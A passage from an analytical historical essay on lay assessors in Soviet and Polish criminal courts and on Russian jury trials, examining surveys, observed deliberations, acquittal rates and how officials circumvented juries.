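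The answers of the 38 per cent also cast doubt on how well it worked to have the presiding judge speak last. People can pretend to agree with a judge only if they know, or think they know, the judge's opinion. Either some judges spoke out of turn, or they revealed their view earlier through their questions to the defendant and their tone in asking them. Zarovneva sided with several Soviet jurists who wanted to improve the order of deliberation.

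Assessors did not have to be threatened to defer to judges. *Ears of the Deaf* (Ivković, 2015) applies status characteristics theory, a sociological account of groups working on a common task, to relations between lay and professional judges in mixed courts. According to the theory, members defer to those they expect to be good at the task, and they take education and occupation as signs of ability. Such deference can be reasonable. A shipyard fitter who thinks the judge knows better which article of the code covers a theft is probably right. He has less reason to defer on whether a shop assistant is lying, where a law degree gives little advantage. Zarovneva's figures do not separate questions of law from questions of credibility.

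The fear of isolation is more peculiar, because if both assessors disagreed with the judge and kept quiet, each would have felt alone although together they had the majority. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Assessors who pretended to agree made it more likely, because they looked like supporters of the judge to the other assessor, who might have joined them.

### How often could two assessors outvote the judge?

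A rough calculation shows how this silence could affect verdicts. Suppose each assessor disagrees with the judge in 25 per cent of cases and holds out in 32 per cent of those, the share left after subtracting the 38 and the 30 per cent. The assessors outvote the judge only when both disagree and both hold out. If they act independently, this happens in (0.25 × 0.32)² = 0.64 per cent of cases, or about one in 156. If everyone who disagreed held out, it would happen in 0.25² = 6.25 per cent of cases, or one in 16.

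The calculation's inputs come loosely from Zarovneva's survey, and none fits it exactly. Her 25 per cent is a share of people, but the calculation uses it as a share of cases. If each assessor had sat in ten cases and a quarter had disagreed at least once, the chance of disagreement in any one case would be only about 2.8 per cent. The 38 and 30 per cent may overlap, since a person can both defer to the judge's competence and fear isolation. If all of the 36 people who feared isolation were also among the 46 who deferred, 62 per cent would remain. On the other hand, the remainder surely includes some assessors whom the judge honestly persuaded, and they did not hold out either. Disagreements are also not independent, because a weak prosecution case will raise doubts in both assessors.

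| Assumption | Assessors outvote the judge in |
|---|---|
| Each disagrees in 25% of cases, 32% hold out | 0.64% of cases (1 in 156) |
| The same, but 62% hold out | 2.4% (1 in 42) |
| The same, but everyone holds out | 6.25% (1 in 16) |
| Both disagree in the same 25% of cases, 32% hold out | 2.6% (1 in 39) |
| Each disagrees in 2.8% of cases, 32% hold out | 0.008% (1 in 12,000) |

The results range from one case in 12,000 to one in 16, so they are useless as an estimate of how often Soviet judges lost a vote. The ratio between them is more informative. Both assessors had to hold out to outvote the judge, so if about two thirds of dissenters gave in, about nine tenths of the lay majorities would disappear, whatever the rate of disagreement. Even this assumes that each assessor's courage was independent of the other's, which is probably wrong. An assessor who heard a colleague object would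 no longer have had to fear isolation, so a single outspoken assessor could have made a good deal of difference.

Assessors could also influence a case without winning a vote. Zarovneva studied their part in decisions and their dissenting opinions, and concluded that they were more active in setting the punishment than on the court's other questions. She explains this by the complexity of the questions, since people conform more when a problem is hard, and guilt and legal classification are harder than choosing between two and three years. Judges may also have been more willing to give way on punishment because a slightly milder sentence carried none of the risks of an acquittal. Either way, assessors may have been shortening or lengthening sentences during the decades when acquittals all but disappeared. Zarovneva gives no figures for this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

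### Her explanations and remedies

Zarovneva calls the professional judge the "leader" of the panel and distinguishes two ways a leader can win the others' agreement. Persuasion appeals to reason and leaves people free to doubt and to compare what they hear with what they know. Suggestion works on feelings and the will, through trust in the judge or through pressure. She concludes that agreement won by suggestion usually violates the equality of the panel's members, and that the decision may in essence reflect only the professional judge's opinion. Critics of the nodders had been making much the same claim.

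Assessors who had served before, had some experience of life and had already tried criminal cases were less open to suggestion. The least active were people who did no "public work", the unpaid duties that Soviet citizens performed in their organisations. Zarovneva also thought that upbringing mattered, and that people who had learned mainly to submit to discipline, or who carried out orders at work without question, would tend to conform on the bench. She warned that someone whom a workplace nominated only for being dutiful might be a passive assessor. This was a more awkward observation than she made it sound, because workplace meetings and party committees had good reason to like dutiful people.

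Her notion of activity also differs from independence from the state. She measured assessors against the "ideal model" of a professional judge, and her scale included "negative" activity with an antisocial direction. The people she found most active were those most involved in official public life. An assessor who pressed a hesitant judge to convict a "parasite" could have scored well.

Most of her remedies were educational. She wanted the justice ministry's local offices to organise training for assessors, with a set programme and textbooks, and the ministry to publish a guide to reading case files. She also wanted candidates to meet a list of requirements, and the same two assessors to sit in both the preparatory session and the trial, so that they knew the case before the first witness appeared.

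She also recommended putting more assessors on each bench, up to six, perhaps beginning with especially grave crimes, and cited Soviet psychologists on how conformity varies with group size. Several jurists had already suggested in the 1950s that regional courts use four or even six assessors in the most dangerous cases. Avrakh had rejected this, arguing that crime was falling, the existing panels coped and larger ones would be cumbersome. Avrakh also opposed the jurist Rakhunov's proposal, published in the newspaper Izvestia in 1957, to divide the court into two boards, arguing that it would restrict the assessors' rights and destroy their equality with the judge. But Rakhunov's scheme might have let the assessors deliberate out of the judge's hearing, which seems unlikely to have harmed them.

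With six assessors, as Zarovneva proposed, far fewer dissenters would be alone. At the same 25 per cent rate of disagreement, an assessor who disagrees with the judge has a 25 per cent chance of an ally on a bench with two assessors, and a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of at least one on a bench with six. But overruling the judge would take four of the six assessors. Even if every dissenter held out, that would happen in only 3.8 per cent of cases, against 6.25 per cent with two assessors. The larger bench does better in doubtful cases. Where each assessor has an even chance of disagreeing, six would outvote the judge 34 per cent of the time and two only 25 per cent. Zarovneva's proposal therefore makes sense mainly as a way to encourage dissenters to speak up and to improve decisions in hard cases, which are probably the ones she had in mind.

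Avrakh proposed a rather different way to improve assessors. When a higher court found a sentence unlawful or unfounded, it should send its ruling for discussion at the workplaces that had elected the assessors. Avrakh expected this to exert serious moral influence on them. Since protests in criminal cases generally followed acquittals, the assessors who had to explain themselves to their workmates would often have been those who had voted to acquit. The measure would have put assessors under some of the pressure that judges already felt.

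### A state-approved record of passivity

A Soviet law institute accepted Zarovneva's dissertation for defence despite these findings. She lists both official examiners, Galkin and Postovoi, among the scholars who had contributed most to the study of assessors. She took her scheme of the influences on judges' convictions from Groshevoi, the secretary of the council that would hear the defence. The krai's justice department had commissioned her 1975 review of the assessors' councils, which organised assessors' work outside hearings. She presented her conclusions in the krai to a meeting of judges and, at two Vladivostok courts, to assessors in training.

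The summary had a print run of 100 copies. Three years earlier, Terebilov had described the equality of judge and assessors to foreign readers without any such survey figures. The Soviet authorities evidently tolerated more frankness among specialists than in books for the public.

Zarovneva's framing made it easier to report that assessors were passive. She quotes Brezhnev telling the recent party congress that greater social and political activity by every citizen was part of the essence of Soviet democracy. Since activity was an official goal, a scholar could report that there was too little of it and offer to help. She calls the assessors' work a mechanism of social self-government that would one day replace the state, and she attributes their passivity to training, character and the psychology of small groups. She discusses only pressure from inside the panel. She does not mention party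 committees approving judges or officials telephoning them, but a 1981 dissertation could hardly have raised the matter, so its absence is no evidence that outside pressure was rare.

Her dissertation was about making assessors more active, which also gave her a motive to find them passive. The assessors, though, had a motive to present themselves as conscientious, and her institute had nothing to gain from an embarrassing result. These pressures do not exactly offset each other, but it would have been strange in 1981 to invent or inflate the figure for assessors who pretended to agree. The figures are more likely to understate deference than to exaggerate it.

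They also complicate the idea that the state wanted assessors only for show. Officials who wanted only that would have had no need for a study of how to make assessors resist suggestion. At least some of the lawyers who looked after the institution seem to have wanted it to work, though Zarovneva's own figures suggest that on many benches it did not.

### Rostov after the Soviet Union

Russia still had people's assessors after the Soviet Union ended. Machura (2003), in *Fairness, justice and legitimacy*, surveyed assessors in Rostov province, in southern Russia. He reports that Russians still called them "the nodders" because they seemed so quiet. His title calls them "people's judges", a term that in Soviet usage meant the professional judges. Machura and Litvinova (2007), in *Lay Judges in Rostov Province*, returned to the region a few years later.

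Machura studied how fair assessors found judges and how much they trusted the courts, whereas Zarovneva had asked what assessors did when they disagreed. An assessor may rate a judge as fair because the judge listened to objections and answered them, or because the assessor never raised any. The 46 people in Primorsky krai who pretended to agree did so because they respected the judge's competence, so they would presumably have rated that judge highly. High trust could therefore be expected both in courts that took laymen seriously and in courts where assessors were content to go along with the judge. Low trust would be easier to interpret, since assessors who left the deliberation room distrustful probably saw something there that caused it.

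Such a survey can reach only the people whom courts used as assessors, and Russian courts did not always choose them properly. In *Posokhov v. Russia* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because a district court had convicted a man in May 2000 without following the rules on the participation of lay judges, so he had not had a "tribunal established by law". Avrakh had cited an earlier example, a 1957 ruling by the Supreme Court of the Russian republic on cases heard by benches that nobody had elected as the law required. If a court kept calling the same few willing people, their good opinion of it would be weak evidence of what other citizens would have thought in their place.

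Landsman (2003), commenting on Machura's article and two others in *Dispatches from the Front*, points out that lay participation is not necessarily democratic. Cuba turned to lay judges, and both Nazi Germany and East Germany used "popular" prosecution. Yet he finds in all three articles, on Russia, Croatia and Spain, that lay participation had come to be seen as an expression of the democratic impulse. He asks whether it can help democratize the courts and, if so, whether it is worth the effort. In Russia, at least, the assessors had come to stand for democracy even though people still laughed at them.

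An assessor's own trust in the courts could spread to the wider public only if he talked about it. Machura found in *Silent Lay Judges* that German lay judges often discussed their service with their families but were more reluctant to discuss it with colleagues and friends. Many had retired and had few contacts, and those who served in criminal courts often met resentment when they described a positive experience. Soviet assessors had a larger audience at their workplaces, and the 1977 Constitution obliged them, for the first time, to report to their voters, as Avrakh had proposed in 1960. An assessor who had privately thought the defendant innocent and said nothing might then have had to explain the court's work to a meeting of his workmates.

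## What observers recorded in deliberations in socialist Poland

Zarovneva had to rely on what assessors were willing to write on a form. Some fifteen years earlier, Polish researchers had used observers to learn what happened in deliberations, without asking anyone who voted.

Poland began introducing mixed courts in 1944 and made them standard in 1950, with one judge and two assessors, as in Soviet courts. From 1964 to 1967, a team at the Polish Academy of Sciences led by the lawyers Sylwester Zawadzki and Leszek Kubicki studied assessors in criminal cases. *Lay Judges in the Polish Criminal Courts* (Pomorski, 1975) presented the results to American readers. Zawadzki and Kubicki had already summarized them in French in *L'élément populaire et le juge professionnel dans la procédure pénale en Pologne* (1972).

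### Clerks in the deliberation room

Polish law kept deliberations secret, so researchers could not sit in, but trainee judges working as court clerks were in the room to keep the minutes. With the Ministry of Justice's permission, the research team had trainees near the end of their training record 257 trials and deliberations in 1965 and 1966. The judges and assessors did not know about the study. The trainees left out names, court locations and anything else that might identify the people involved.

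The judges and assessors were therefore not performing for a researcher, which is a great advantage over questionnaires. The weakness is that somebody had to decide in each case whether the discussion was genuine and whether an assessor had influenced the verdict. The trainees were about to become judges and may have shared the profession's low opinion of assessors. The team firmly supported lay participation, according to *Notes critiques* (Murzynowski 1972), a review of the team's 1970 book. These leanings would push the findings in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which was stronger.

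In 20.6 per cent of the deliberations, the judge ignored the assessors' opinions, or even their presence, and announced the decision. In another 31.1 per cent, the judge followed some of the forms of a deliberation but proposed a solution at the start and visibly imposed it. In 8.0 per cent, the judge invited the assessors to propose a solution and they offered none, so the judge decided alone. In the remaining 40.3 per cent, the judge and assessors had a real discussion, in which the assessors gave their views before they knew the judge's.

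Zawadzki and Kubicki concede that in the first three groups, 59.7 per cent of the total, a single judge in effect made the decision, although the court was supposed to have three equal members. The assessors' passivity explains only a small part of this. Judges left room for the assessors to speak first in 48.3 per cent of deliberations, and the assessors did so in five out of six of these. Some judges may have invited opinions only from assessors who had already seemed lively at the trial, which would inflate that proportion. Even so, the nickname "nodders" wrongly implies that the assessors were to blame for their silence, which in Poland at least the judge had usually imposed.

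### How disagreements ended

The trainees found that assessors had clearly influenced almost 40 per cent of the verdicts. Pomorski was struck that this share nearly equalled the share of open discussions, and took this as support for the view that the judge's attitude decides whether assessors matter. This is plausible, but the same trainee reported both the openness of the discussion and the assessors' influence, and someone who had just watched an assessor win a point would naturally describe the discussion as open.

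The judge and the assessors disagreed about the sentence in a little over half of the deliberations. Gaberle's article *Rozbieżności między sędziami a ławnikami na tle wymiaru kary* draws on the project's material and compares how these disagreements ended with what about 1,300 experienced assessors said in a questionnaire.

| How the disagreement ended | Recorded by trainees | Reported by assessors |
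|---|---|---|
| Agreement through discussion | 40.6% | 61.0% |
| Compromise | 44.2% | 12.0% |
| Majority vote | 15.2% | 13.3% |

The two columns define compromise somewhat differently. The trainees' figure covers compromises a judge obtained by pressure, while the assessors' covers those in which one side raised its proposal and the other lowered it. Still, Gaberle convincingly explains the gap by arguing that many assessors had struck a bargain under pressure from the judge and remembered it as an agreement. The vote figures barely differ, perhaps because a vote is harder to misremember. A few assessors were blunter on the form. One wrote that the judge sometimes had the sentence written out during the trial, and another mentioned anger and haggling. If assessors in Vladivostok remembered things in the same way, Zarovneva's survey understated how often they gave in.

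Polish judges and assessors most often settled their disagreements by compromise, which meant that judges also made concessions. The case files did not record these compromises.

In 16 cases, or 6.3 per cent, the two assessors outvoted the judge. This rate is as high as the most generous estimate that Zarovneva's figures allowed for Soviet courts. About 21 disagreements over the sentence came to a vote, so judges who let one get that far probably lost more often than not. Only four of the 16 outvoted judges wrote a dissenting opinion. A historian searching these files for judges' dissents would therefore have found only four cases, although the trainees had seen assessors influence about a hundred.

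### Mostly about the sentence

The assessors mostly influenced punishment. Pomorski reports that they moved the sentence in the defendant's favour in 70 per cent of cases and in the prosecution's favour in 16 per cent. They moved the decision on guilt in the defendant's favour in 10 per cent and in the prosecution's favour in 2 per cent. These figures add up to 98 per cent, so they are probably shares of the hundred or so verdicts that assessors influenced, not of all 257. If so, assessors helped the defendant on the question of guilt in about ten cases. Some of these defendants may have been convicted of a lesser offence rather than acquitted, but ten cases in 257 would still be notable beside Soviet courts, which acquitted about 1 per cent of defendants.

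To see how much judges and assessors differed, the team asked both to sentence the same imaginary defendant. A 32-year-old cashier at a state enterprise had forged documents over five months and taken 48,000 zlotys. A colleague whose signature she had forged had spent several weeks in custody as a suspect. The cashier's husband had left her without support, and one of her two children had bone tuberculosis. She had spent most of the money on a nurse and a summer at a health resort for the child, and a good deal of it on elegant clothes. The law prescribed two to ten years in prison.

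Of the 107 judges who answered, 86 per cent chose a sentence of between two and a half and four years, compared with only 49 per cent of the assessors. Nearly a third of the assessors were milder, including some who suspended the sentence or went below the legal minimum, which no judge did, and about 16 per cent were harsher. The assessors' choices thus varied much more than the judges'. A judge who corrected an assessor for proposing an unlawful sentence was not being overbearing. But Gaberle found that ignorance of the law did not explain most of the disagreements, since two thirds of the judges said that only a few assessors proposed unlawful penalties.

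The assessors also disagreed with official policy, which punished theft of state property more severely than theft from private persons. Of the judges who answered, 88 per cent had noticed that assessors wanted lower sentences for small thefts from the state, and about 40 per cent of the assessors called the usual sentences for such thefts too severe. In the term from 1965 to 1967, 50.7 per cent of all Polish assessors belonged to the ruling Polish United Workers' Party. The team's reports do not separate party members' answers from the rest, so non-members may have done most of the objecting. But with a party share this high, membership probably did not make people reliable supporters of official sentencing policy.

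Assessors were not always mild, and more than half of those who answered wanted heavier punishment for brawls and beatings. The team also compared cases that judges tried alone with similar cases that they tried with assessors, a comparison that Soviet practice hardly allowed. Zawadzki and Kubicki report that benches with assessors were much more severe on "hooliganism" (fights, assaults, offences against officials) and theft of private property. However, judges sat alone mainly in petty cases, so the cases that went to a full bench were probably worse even when the offence had the same name. The result still agrees with what the assessors said they wanted, and it is some evidence that their presence made a difference.

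### Why lawyers thought assessors did nothing

In the team's survey, 46 per cent of judges said that assessors never influenced verdicts, while 85 per cent of defence lawyers and 73 per cent of prosecutors said that assessors rarely did. Pomorski concludes that the observations refute the lawyers' view that lay participation was for show.

The defence lawyers and prosecutors had never been in the deliberation room. Only about a quarter of the defence lawyers and just under half of the prosecutors answered the survey, and those who did may have felt more strongly about assessors than those who did not.

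The judges' answers are harder to explain, since judges had taken part in the deliberations. Some may have understood "influence" as being overruled. According to Murzynowski, half of the judges agreed that assessors influenced verdicts but added that they themselves seldom changed position as a result. A judge who first favoured a two-year sentence and settled on eighteen months could easily believe that he had changed his mind on his own. A simpler possibility is that many of the judges who saw no influence had allowed none. Judges dominated 52 per cent of the recorded deliberations, and 46 per cent of the judges surveyed saw no influence. These may largely have been the same judges, if each ran deliberations in much the same way every time.

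The assessors, by contrast, overstated their influence. More than 80 per cent said that they influenced verdicts, though only 29 per cent were firm about it. The trainees' figure of 40 per cent falls between the lawyers' and the assessors' estimates, roughly where one would expect the truth to be if pride biased both groups.

Zawadzki and Kubicki write that the view of lay participation as a facade was fairly widespread among lawyers and the general population. They attribute this reputation to the assessors who sat entirely under a judge's control. If they are right, Polish assessors did more than the public gave them credit for, but they did little to improve the public's view of the courts.

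The directors add that even a silent assessor could be useful, because a judge had to organize his reasoning before explaining it to two strangers. Many of the lawyers agreed that judges prepared better when assessors were present. This may well be true, but neither the observations nor the survey could measure it.

### Assessors as the judge's excuse

Polish lawyers said that assessors covered for the judge, rather than for the state as the facade thesis holds. Pomorski reports that when officials criticised a verdict, the judge could answer that the assessors had outvoted him. A quarter of the judges surveyed thought that assessors strengthened the court's independence. One, a party member in his thirties, explained that a judge answers to his superiors for carrying out criminal policy (the official line on how severely to punish), whereas an assessor does not care about it and is therefore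 completely independent.

One recorded deliberation shows why a judge might want such an excuse. The assessors proposed a suspended sentence. The judge objected that this was too lenient, and said her superiors would criticise her because she had recently imposed many suspended sentences. All three argued freely, and she eventually gave way, so the bench imposed the suspended sentence unanimously. She could not then truthfully have said that the assessors had outvoted her. If she had voted against them, the defendant would have received the same sentence and she would have had her excuse. Perhaps the assessors had persuaded her, or perhaps the excuse was more awkward to use than it sounds.

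A judge's excuse that the assessors had outvoted him worked only if his superiors believed that this sometimes happened, and most prosecutors thought that assessors rarely mattered. Because deliberations were secret, he needed a written dissent to prove that he had lost the vote. Twelve of the 16 outvoted judges did not write one, and some of them may have been content with the result.

A dissent also gave the appeal court, which had no assessors, a reason to look at the case. According to Pomorski, appeal courts upheld the assessors' position in 42 per cent of the cases in which an outvoted judge had dissented. Zawadzki and Kubicki describe the figure slightly differently, as the share of cases with a dissent in which the appeal court accepted the milder sentence the assessors had proposed, and regard it as proof that lay participation was useful. The figure is respectable, given that professional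 judges were choosing between laymen and a colleague, but it also suggests that decisions in which assessors outvoted the judge often did not survive appeal.

The excuse depends on assessors having some independence, since a judge cannot credibly attribute a verdict to people who are known to agree with everything. In this respect it is the opposite of a facade. However, a judge who used it to protect his own lenient verdict still misrepresented who had made the decision.

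### Hungary and Czechoslovakia

The sociologist Kálmán Kulcsár led a large study of Hungarian assessors in the 1960s, published in English as *People's assessors in the courts* (1982). According to Badó, Feleky and Lőrinczi's *Reprezentativitás a magyar ülnökrendszerben* (2016), his sample consisted of 1,223 assessors serving in October 1968 in Budapest and ten counties. A similar number answered each of the two Polish questionnaires for assessors. Gaberle's comparison is a reason to be cautious about any such survey, because the Polish assessors described their deliberations noticeably more favorably than the trainees did.

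Hungarian lawyers were as sceptical as Polish ones. Badó and colleagues, citing Kulcsár, write that the Soviet-style courts did nothing to strengthen lawyers' belief that lay participation served a sensible purpose. The researchers suspected that myths and professional superiority had shaped this opinion more than the experience of insiders. They planned to question nearly all of Hungary's roughly 5,000 active assessors, but the head of the national court administration halted the paper survey, and they ended up with 348 assessors and 109 judges. Meanwhile, the government had proposed to remove assessors from most criminal cases, arguing that a totalitarian state had introduced them in 1949 to subdue an independent judiciary. Badó and colleagues find this argument strained, since many democracies have mixed courts that work in much the same way.

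The Hungarian government's argument fits the Polish evidence poorly. If the party put assessors on the bench to keep judges obedient, it must have expected them to affect decisions, so it can't also have meant them as mere decoration. Murzynowski reports a similar view among some Polish lawyers, who thought assessors had mattered politically only in the early years, when part of the judiciary was still far from accepting socialism. On this account, assessors were at first a means of control and became unnecessary once the judges had changed.

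In Czechoslovakia, courts had used laymen since the nineteenth century. *Laický prvek a zákon o zlidovění soudnictví* (2015), a study of the law that "popularised" the courts, finds that their use grew after the liberation of 1945 and again after the communist takeover of February 1948. Pomorski notes that Czechoslovak lay judges, unlike Polish ones, also sat on appeals, so a professional bench did not automatically have the last word. Kolumber (2025), in *Justice Under Party Control*, describes how the party controlled the judiciary by other means between 1948 and 1989, through oversight, selective recruitment and internal discipline. He also finds that the regime systematically destroyed, displaced or failed to preserve court records, which makes it harder to reconstruct what any member of these courts did.

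### From Polish courts to Soviet ones

Soviet and Polish benches were the same size and followed nearly the same rules, and assessors in both countries were most active on punishment. The Polish figures suggest how similar activity could have occurred in Soviet courts without leaving traces in the files, but they are weaker evidence that it was equally common there.

Polish judges probably had somewhat more freedom than Soviet ones. Poland kept its old system of appointing judges, partly because lawyers feared that elected judges would depend on local powers. Wagner (1966), in *The Russian Judiciary Act of 1922 and Some Comments on the Administration*, contrasts the Bolsheviks, who abolished the old courts outright, with post-war Poland, which replaced its pre-war law gradually. As late as 1948, the Polish Supreme Court allowed judges to follow pre-war decisions that did not conflict with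 the new system. In the Soviet Union, by Wagner's figures, 95.5 per cent of lower-court judges were party members in 1935, and they also faced recall and re-election. Soviet judges therefore had more to fear from a lenient verdict and more reason to keep deliberations short.

The cases also differed. Polish assessors sat in only about half of all criminal trials, some 200,000 a year, because a single judge could try petty offences. Soviet assessors sat in a larger share of cases, including many in which there was little to discuss. For both reasons the Polish 40 per cent is probably too high for Soviet courts, though nobody can say by how much. The figure also dates from the mid-1960s, and it would be rash to apply it to the 1930s, when the judges and the dangers were different.

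One difference might work the other way, because a judge with little or no legal training, like many of those elected in the Kursk region in 1949, had less learning with which to intimidate two assessors. In Poland, manual workers, assessors with only elementary schooling and those with ties to the countryside disagreed with the judge more than average, but the most influential assessors were older and better educated.

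Party rule does not fully explain why professional judges dominated lay judges. Kużelewski, who was serving as a lay judge in Białystok after socialism ended, writes in *Lay judges in criminal proceedings* that research still finds the significance of Polish lay judges rather marginal. *The Role of Lay Judges in the Process of Adjudication*, a later study of Polish courts, lists "deliberation without deliberation" as one type of deliberation. Judges who know the law and have many cases to get through may be impatient with lay judges even without party influence.

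### Routine thefts and political trials

Assessors could have had real influence in ordinary cases while serving as a facade in political ones. The Polish observations can't rule this out. If one trial in 200 had been politically sensitive, a sample of 257 would have contained one or two such trials on average, with about a 28% chance of containing none (0.995²⁵⁷ ≈ 0.28). The trainees' reports also left out the details that would identify a sensitive case.

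Outside control of ordinary sentences was loose. Binding Supreme Court guidelines and supervision by superiors set the general level of severity, and officials could achieve most of what they wanted even if assessors took six months off some sentences. Gaberle thought assessors' leniency with prison terms was too slight to weaken deterrence, though he worried about the low fines they favoured. In a political trial, officials would care about the particular verdict rather than the average severity of sentences. Wagner asserts that the regular Soviet courts decided the great majority of political cases before the trial began. If so, assessors could not influence the outcome of those cases.

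Polish court presidents could also keep sensitive cases away from troublesome assessors. They assigned assessors to particular cases by name, and Pomorski reports that judges had been found to take advantage of this. Presidents could also declare a case too complex for laymen and give it to three professional judges, and nobody could review that decision. In *Participation of Assessors in Criminal Justice in Poland* (1982), Murzynowski still complained that presidents had too much power to take cases away from assessors.

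A court president who wanted a safe verdict could therefore do without lay assessors, except in capital cases. Those always went to two judges and three assessors, however complex they were. So the law required a lay majority only in the gravest trials, and the court president chose the assessors.

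## What changed in Russia when juries replaced assessors

Russian reformers of the early 1990s had jurors deliberate without a judge, unlike the lay people the Polish trainees observed, who deliberated with one. For some years, Russia used both juries and people's assessors. This is the closest the history of people's assessors comes to an experiment, although defendants, prosecutors and judges all influenced which cases went to juries.

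### A choice of bench

Russia adopted its jury law on July 16, 1993, and it took effect on November 1. In *The Jury Trial in Russia*, Plotkin, an American appeal judge who had taken part in an exchange with Russia, writes that the reformers wanted to protect the independence of the courts, control the power of judges, involve citizens in justice and win respect for the courts at home and abroad. A jury could serve both of the first two aims, though they seem to conflict. A judge who does not decide guilt has less power over the defendant, and his superiors have less reason to pressure him.

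The reform began as an experiment in regional courts. The accused could choose between twelve jurors and the old bench of a judge and two assessors, while the prosecutor and the victim had no say. The accused had to ask for a jury by the end of the investigation. Nobody could withdraw the request once the judge had confirmed it at a closed hearing.

The court drew the jurors' names by lot, whereas workplace meetings had nominated the assessors. The jurors elected a foreman, who chaired their deliberation, wrote down their answers to the court's questions and passed requests to the judge. The judge still had a good deal of influence through questioning the candidates, explaining the law and framing the issues. He could also excuse a candidate "for other reasons", a phrase Plotkin thought open to abuse. But he was no longer present when the lay people deliberated and voted. Assessors kept sitting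 in other cases until new procedural codes dropped them in the early 2000s, which left professional judges to try most cases without lay members.

### Acquittals with and without a judge in the room

Jackson and Kovalev (2016), in *Lay Adjudication in Europe*, put the acquittal rate at 0.5 per cent in trials by judges and 10 to 20 per cent in jury trials. The gap was wider in 2024, when juries acquitted 26 per cent of defendants and judges fewer than 0.5 per cent, according to figures that Eva Merkacheva, a member of the president's human rights council, gave Vladimir Putin. The newspaper Kommersant reported them in *Заседателей усиливают президентским поручением* (2026).

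Late Soviet courts, in which assessors sat with judges, acquitted roughly 1 per cent of defendants. Judges without assessors now acquit about half as often or less, a fall of less than one percentage point. Juries, which deliberate without the judge, acquit at 20 to 50 times the rate of judges. The Soviet figure is only an estimate, and Russia has since introduced a form of plea-bargaining, which lowers the judges' acquittal rate by adding uncontested convictions. Still, the comparison suggests that assessors seldom decided whether a defendant was convicted. It does not cover sentencing, where Zarovneva and the Polish researchers found assessors most active.

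Juries and judges try different kinds of cases. Juries hear mostly very serious charges, and only when the accused asks for them, which someone with a plausible defence has more reason to do. Many defendants before a judge admit their guilt. If nine in ten did and judges never acquitted them, an overall acquittal rate of 0.5 per cent would mean 5 per cent among those who contest the charge, still only about a fifth of the juries' rate in 2024. Prosecutors' choices probably bias the comparison in the other direction. Jackson and Kovalev describe prosecutors reducing charges to keep cases they might lose away from juries, so juries may not hear some of the weakest prosecutions.

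A higher acquittal rate is not the same as better justice. Jurors acquitted Russian officers accused of murdering Chechen civilians, and they acquitted young men accused of hate crimes against ethnic minorities. Russian officials and journalists cited such verdicts as proof that juries were biased. Some of the verdicts may have been biased, but the jurors were clearly not just deferring to a judge.

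### Acquittals that did not last

Higher courts quashed most of the acquittals. Nikolai Timoshin, deputy chairman of the Supreme Court, gave the yearly figures at a meeting in October 2026. The business newspaper Vedomosti covered the meeting in *Как в Верховном суде обсудили реформу института присяжных заседателей* (2026).

| Year | Share of defendants acquitted by juries whose acquittals higher courts quashed |
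|---|---|
| 2021 | 72.5% |
| 2022 | 65% |
| 2023 | 75.6% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 81.5% |

If juries acquitted 26 per cent of defendants in 2024 and higher courts overturned 70 per cent of those acquittals, about 7.8 per cent of defendants remained acquitted (0.26 × 0.30). This estimate is rough because some of the overturned acquittals may date from earlier years, and a second jury may acquit again. But 7.8 per cent is more than 15 times the judges' acquittal rate, so juries changed the final outcome for some defendants even after review by higher courts.

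An appeal court may not overturn a verdict just because it disagrees with it, so reversals usually rest on a breach of procedure. The strict separation of judge and jury created many opportunities for such breaches. For example, jurors had to leave the courtroom while the lawyers argued over procedural matters, including what the jurors could hear. Other possible breaches included a juror's undisclosed relative with a criminal record and contradictory answers on the question sheet.

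Alexander Kozlov, a judge of the Moscow regional court, told the October meeting that higher courts mainly quash acquittals because the defence has influenced jurors unlawfully. Svetlana Volodina, president of the Federal Chamber of Lawyers, answered that breaches serious enough to overturn a verdict seem to occur only in acquittals. Accidental breaches should affect acquittals and convictions about equally, so if she is roughly right, either defence lawyers are the main offenders or higher courts look much harder at acquittals. Kommersant quotes another lawyer, Sergei Uzdensky, who says that he and his colleagues have repeatedly seen judges, prosecutors and police officers discuss a case with its jurors. All three have a professional interest in the answer. Neither side gave the most useful figure, the share of jury convictions that higher courts quash.

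Soviet-era pressure on trial judges also persisted. According to Kommersant's *Верховный суд предложил реформу суда присяжных в России* (2026), a reversal lowers a judge's performance figures, so judges may encourage the defence to give up a jury in return for a more predictable result.

### How officials got around juries

Jackson and Kovalev show that police, prosecutors and judges had several ways to avoid an unwelcome verdict without needing a higher court to overturn it. The most open was to change the law, as parliament did at the end of 2008 when it took terrorism and espionage cases away from juries. The change came into force within weeks. The bill's sponsors argued that juries in the North Caucasus acquitted too often because of clan loyalties, hostility to the government and intimidation, but they gave parliament no data on intimidation or bias.

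Prosecutors could also choose a charge that did not carry the right to a jury. In one case, a group was accused of pouring concentrated sulphuric acid on a beauty-contest finalist. The authorities expected a jury to acquit, so they reduced the charge from attempted aggravated murder to deliberate grievous bodily harm, which only judges could try and which was much more likely to end in conviction.

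In 2003, 286 of the 2,072 defendants who had asked for a jury (13.8 per cent) withdrew the request, and in 2012 the share reached 25.8 per cent. Supreme Court judges and provincial court officials told a researcher in interviews that some judges offered an off-the-record deal at the preliminary hearing, a milder sentence in exchange for a trial by three professional judges. The defendant had only the judge's word that the deal would be kept, but a defendant who refused risked a harsh sentence if the jury convicted. Some defence lawyers who felt unsure of themselves in front of jurors also advised their clients to give up the jury.

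Even when a jury sat, the court could dismiss it. Critics allege that courts did this in several prominent cases when an acquittal looked likely. The Supreme Court made this easier in 2005 by ruling that a trial becomes invalid whenever the presiding judge drops out for any reason, so replacing the judge was enough to dismiss the jury.

The case of Igor Sutyagin, a scientist tried for espionage in Moscow in 2004, raised the possibility that the jury's membership had been tampered with. His lawyers said that one juror had come from another court's list. After the verdict, they learned that he was allegedly a former intelligence officer. He had not mentioned this when the judge asked the candidates about such links, so the defence had not known to challenge him. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the defence had had its chance to object. In 2011 the European Court of Human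 Rights found the trial unfair because the court had replaced the presiding judge midway, and saw no need to examine the jury complaint separately. The allegation remains unproven, but the state had a strong interest in the verdict, and an agent on a jury would have been much harder to detect than a telephone call to a judge.

Jackson and Kovalev conclude that the Russian jury has become "decorative", a word they take from Stephen Thaman, an American scholar of comparative criminal procedure. The assessors, or "nodders", had a vote alongside the judge and were said not to use it, whereas jurors used theirs but officials kept cases away from them or undid their verdicts. The jury comes close to a facade because it decides so few cases. By Timoshin's figures, juries heard 643 of 540,962 criminal cases in 2025, about one in 840.

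### The plan to put the judge back in the room

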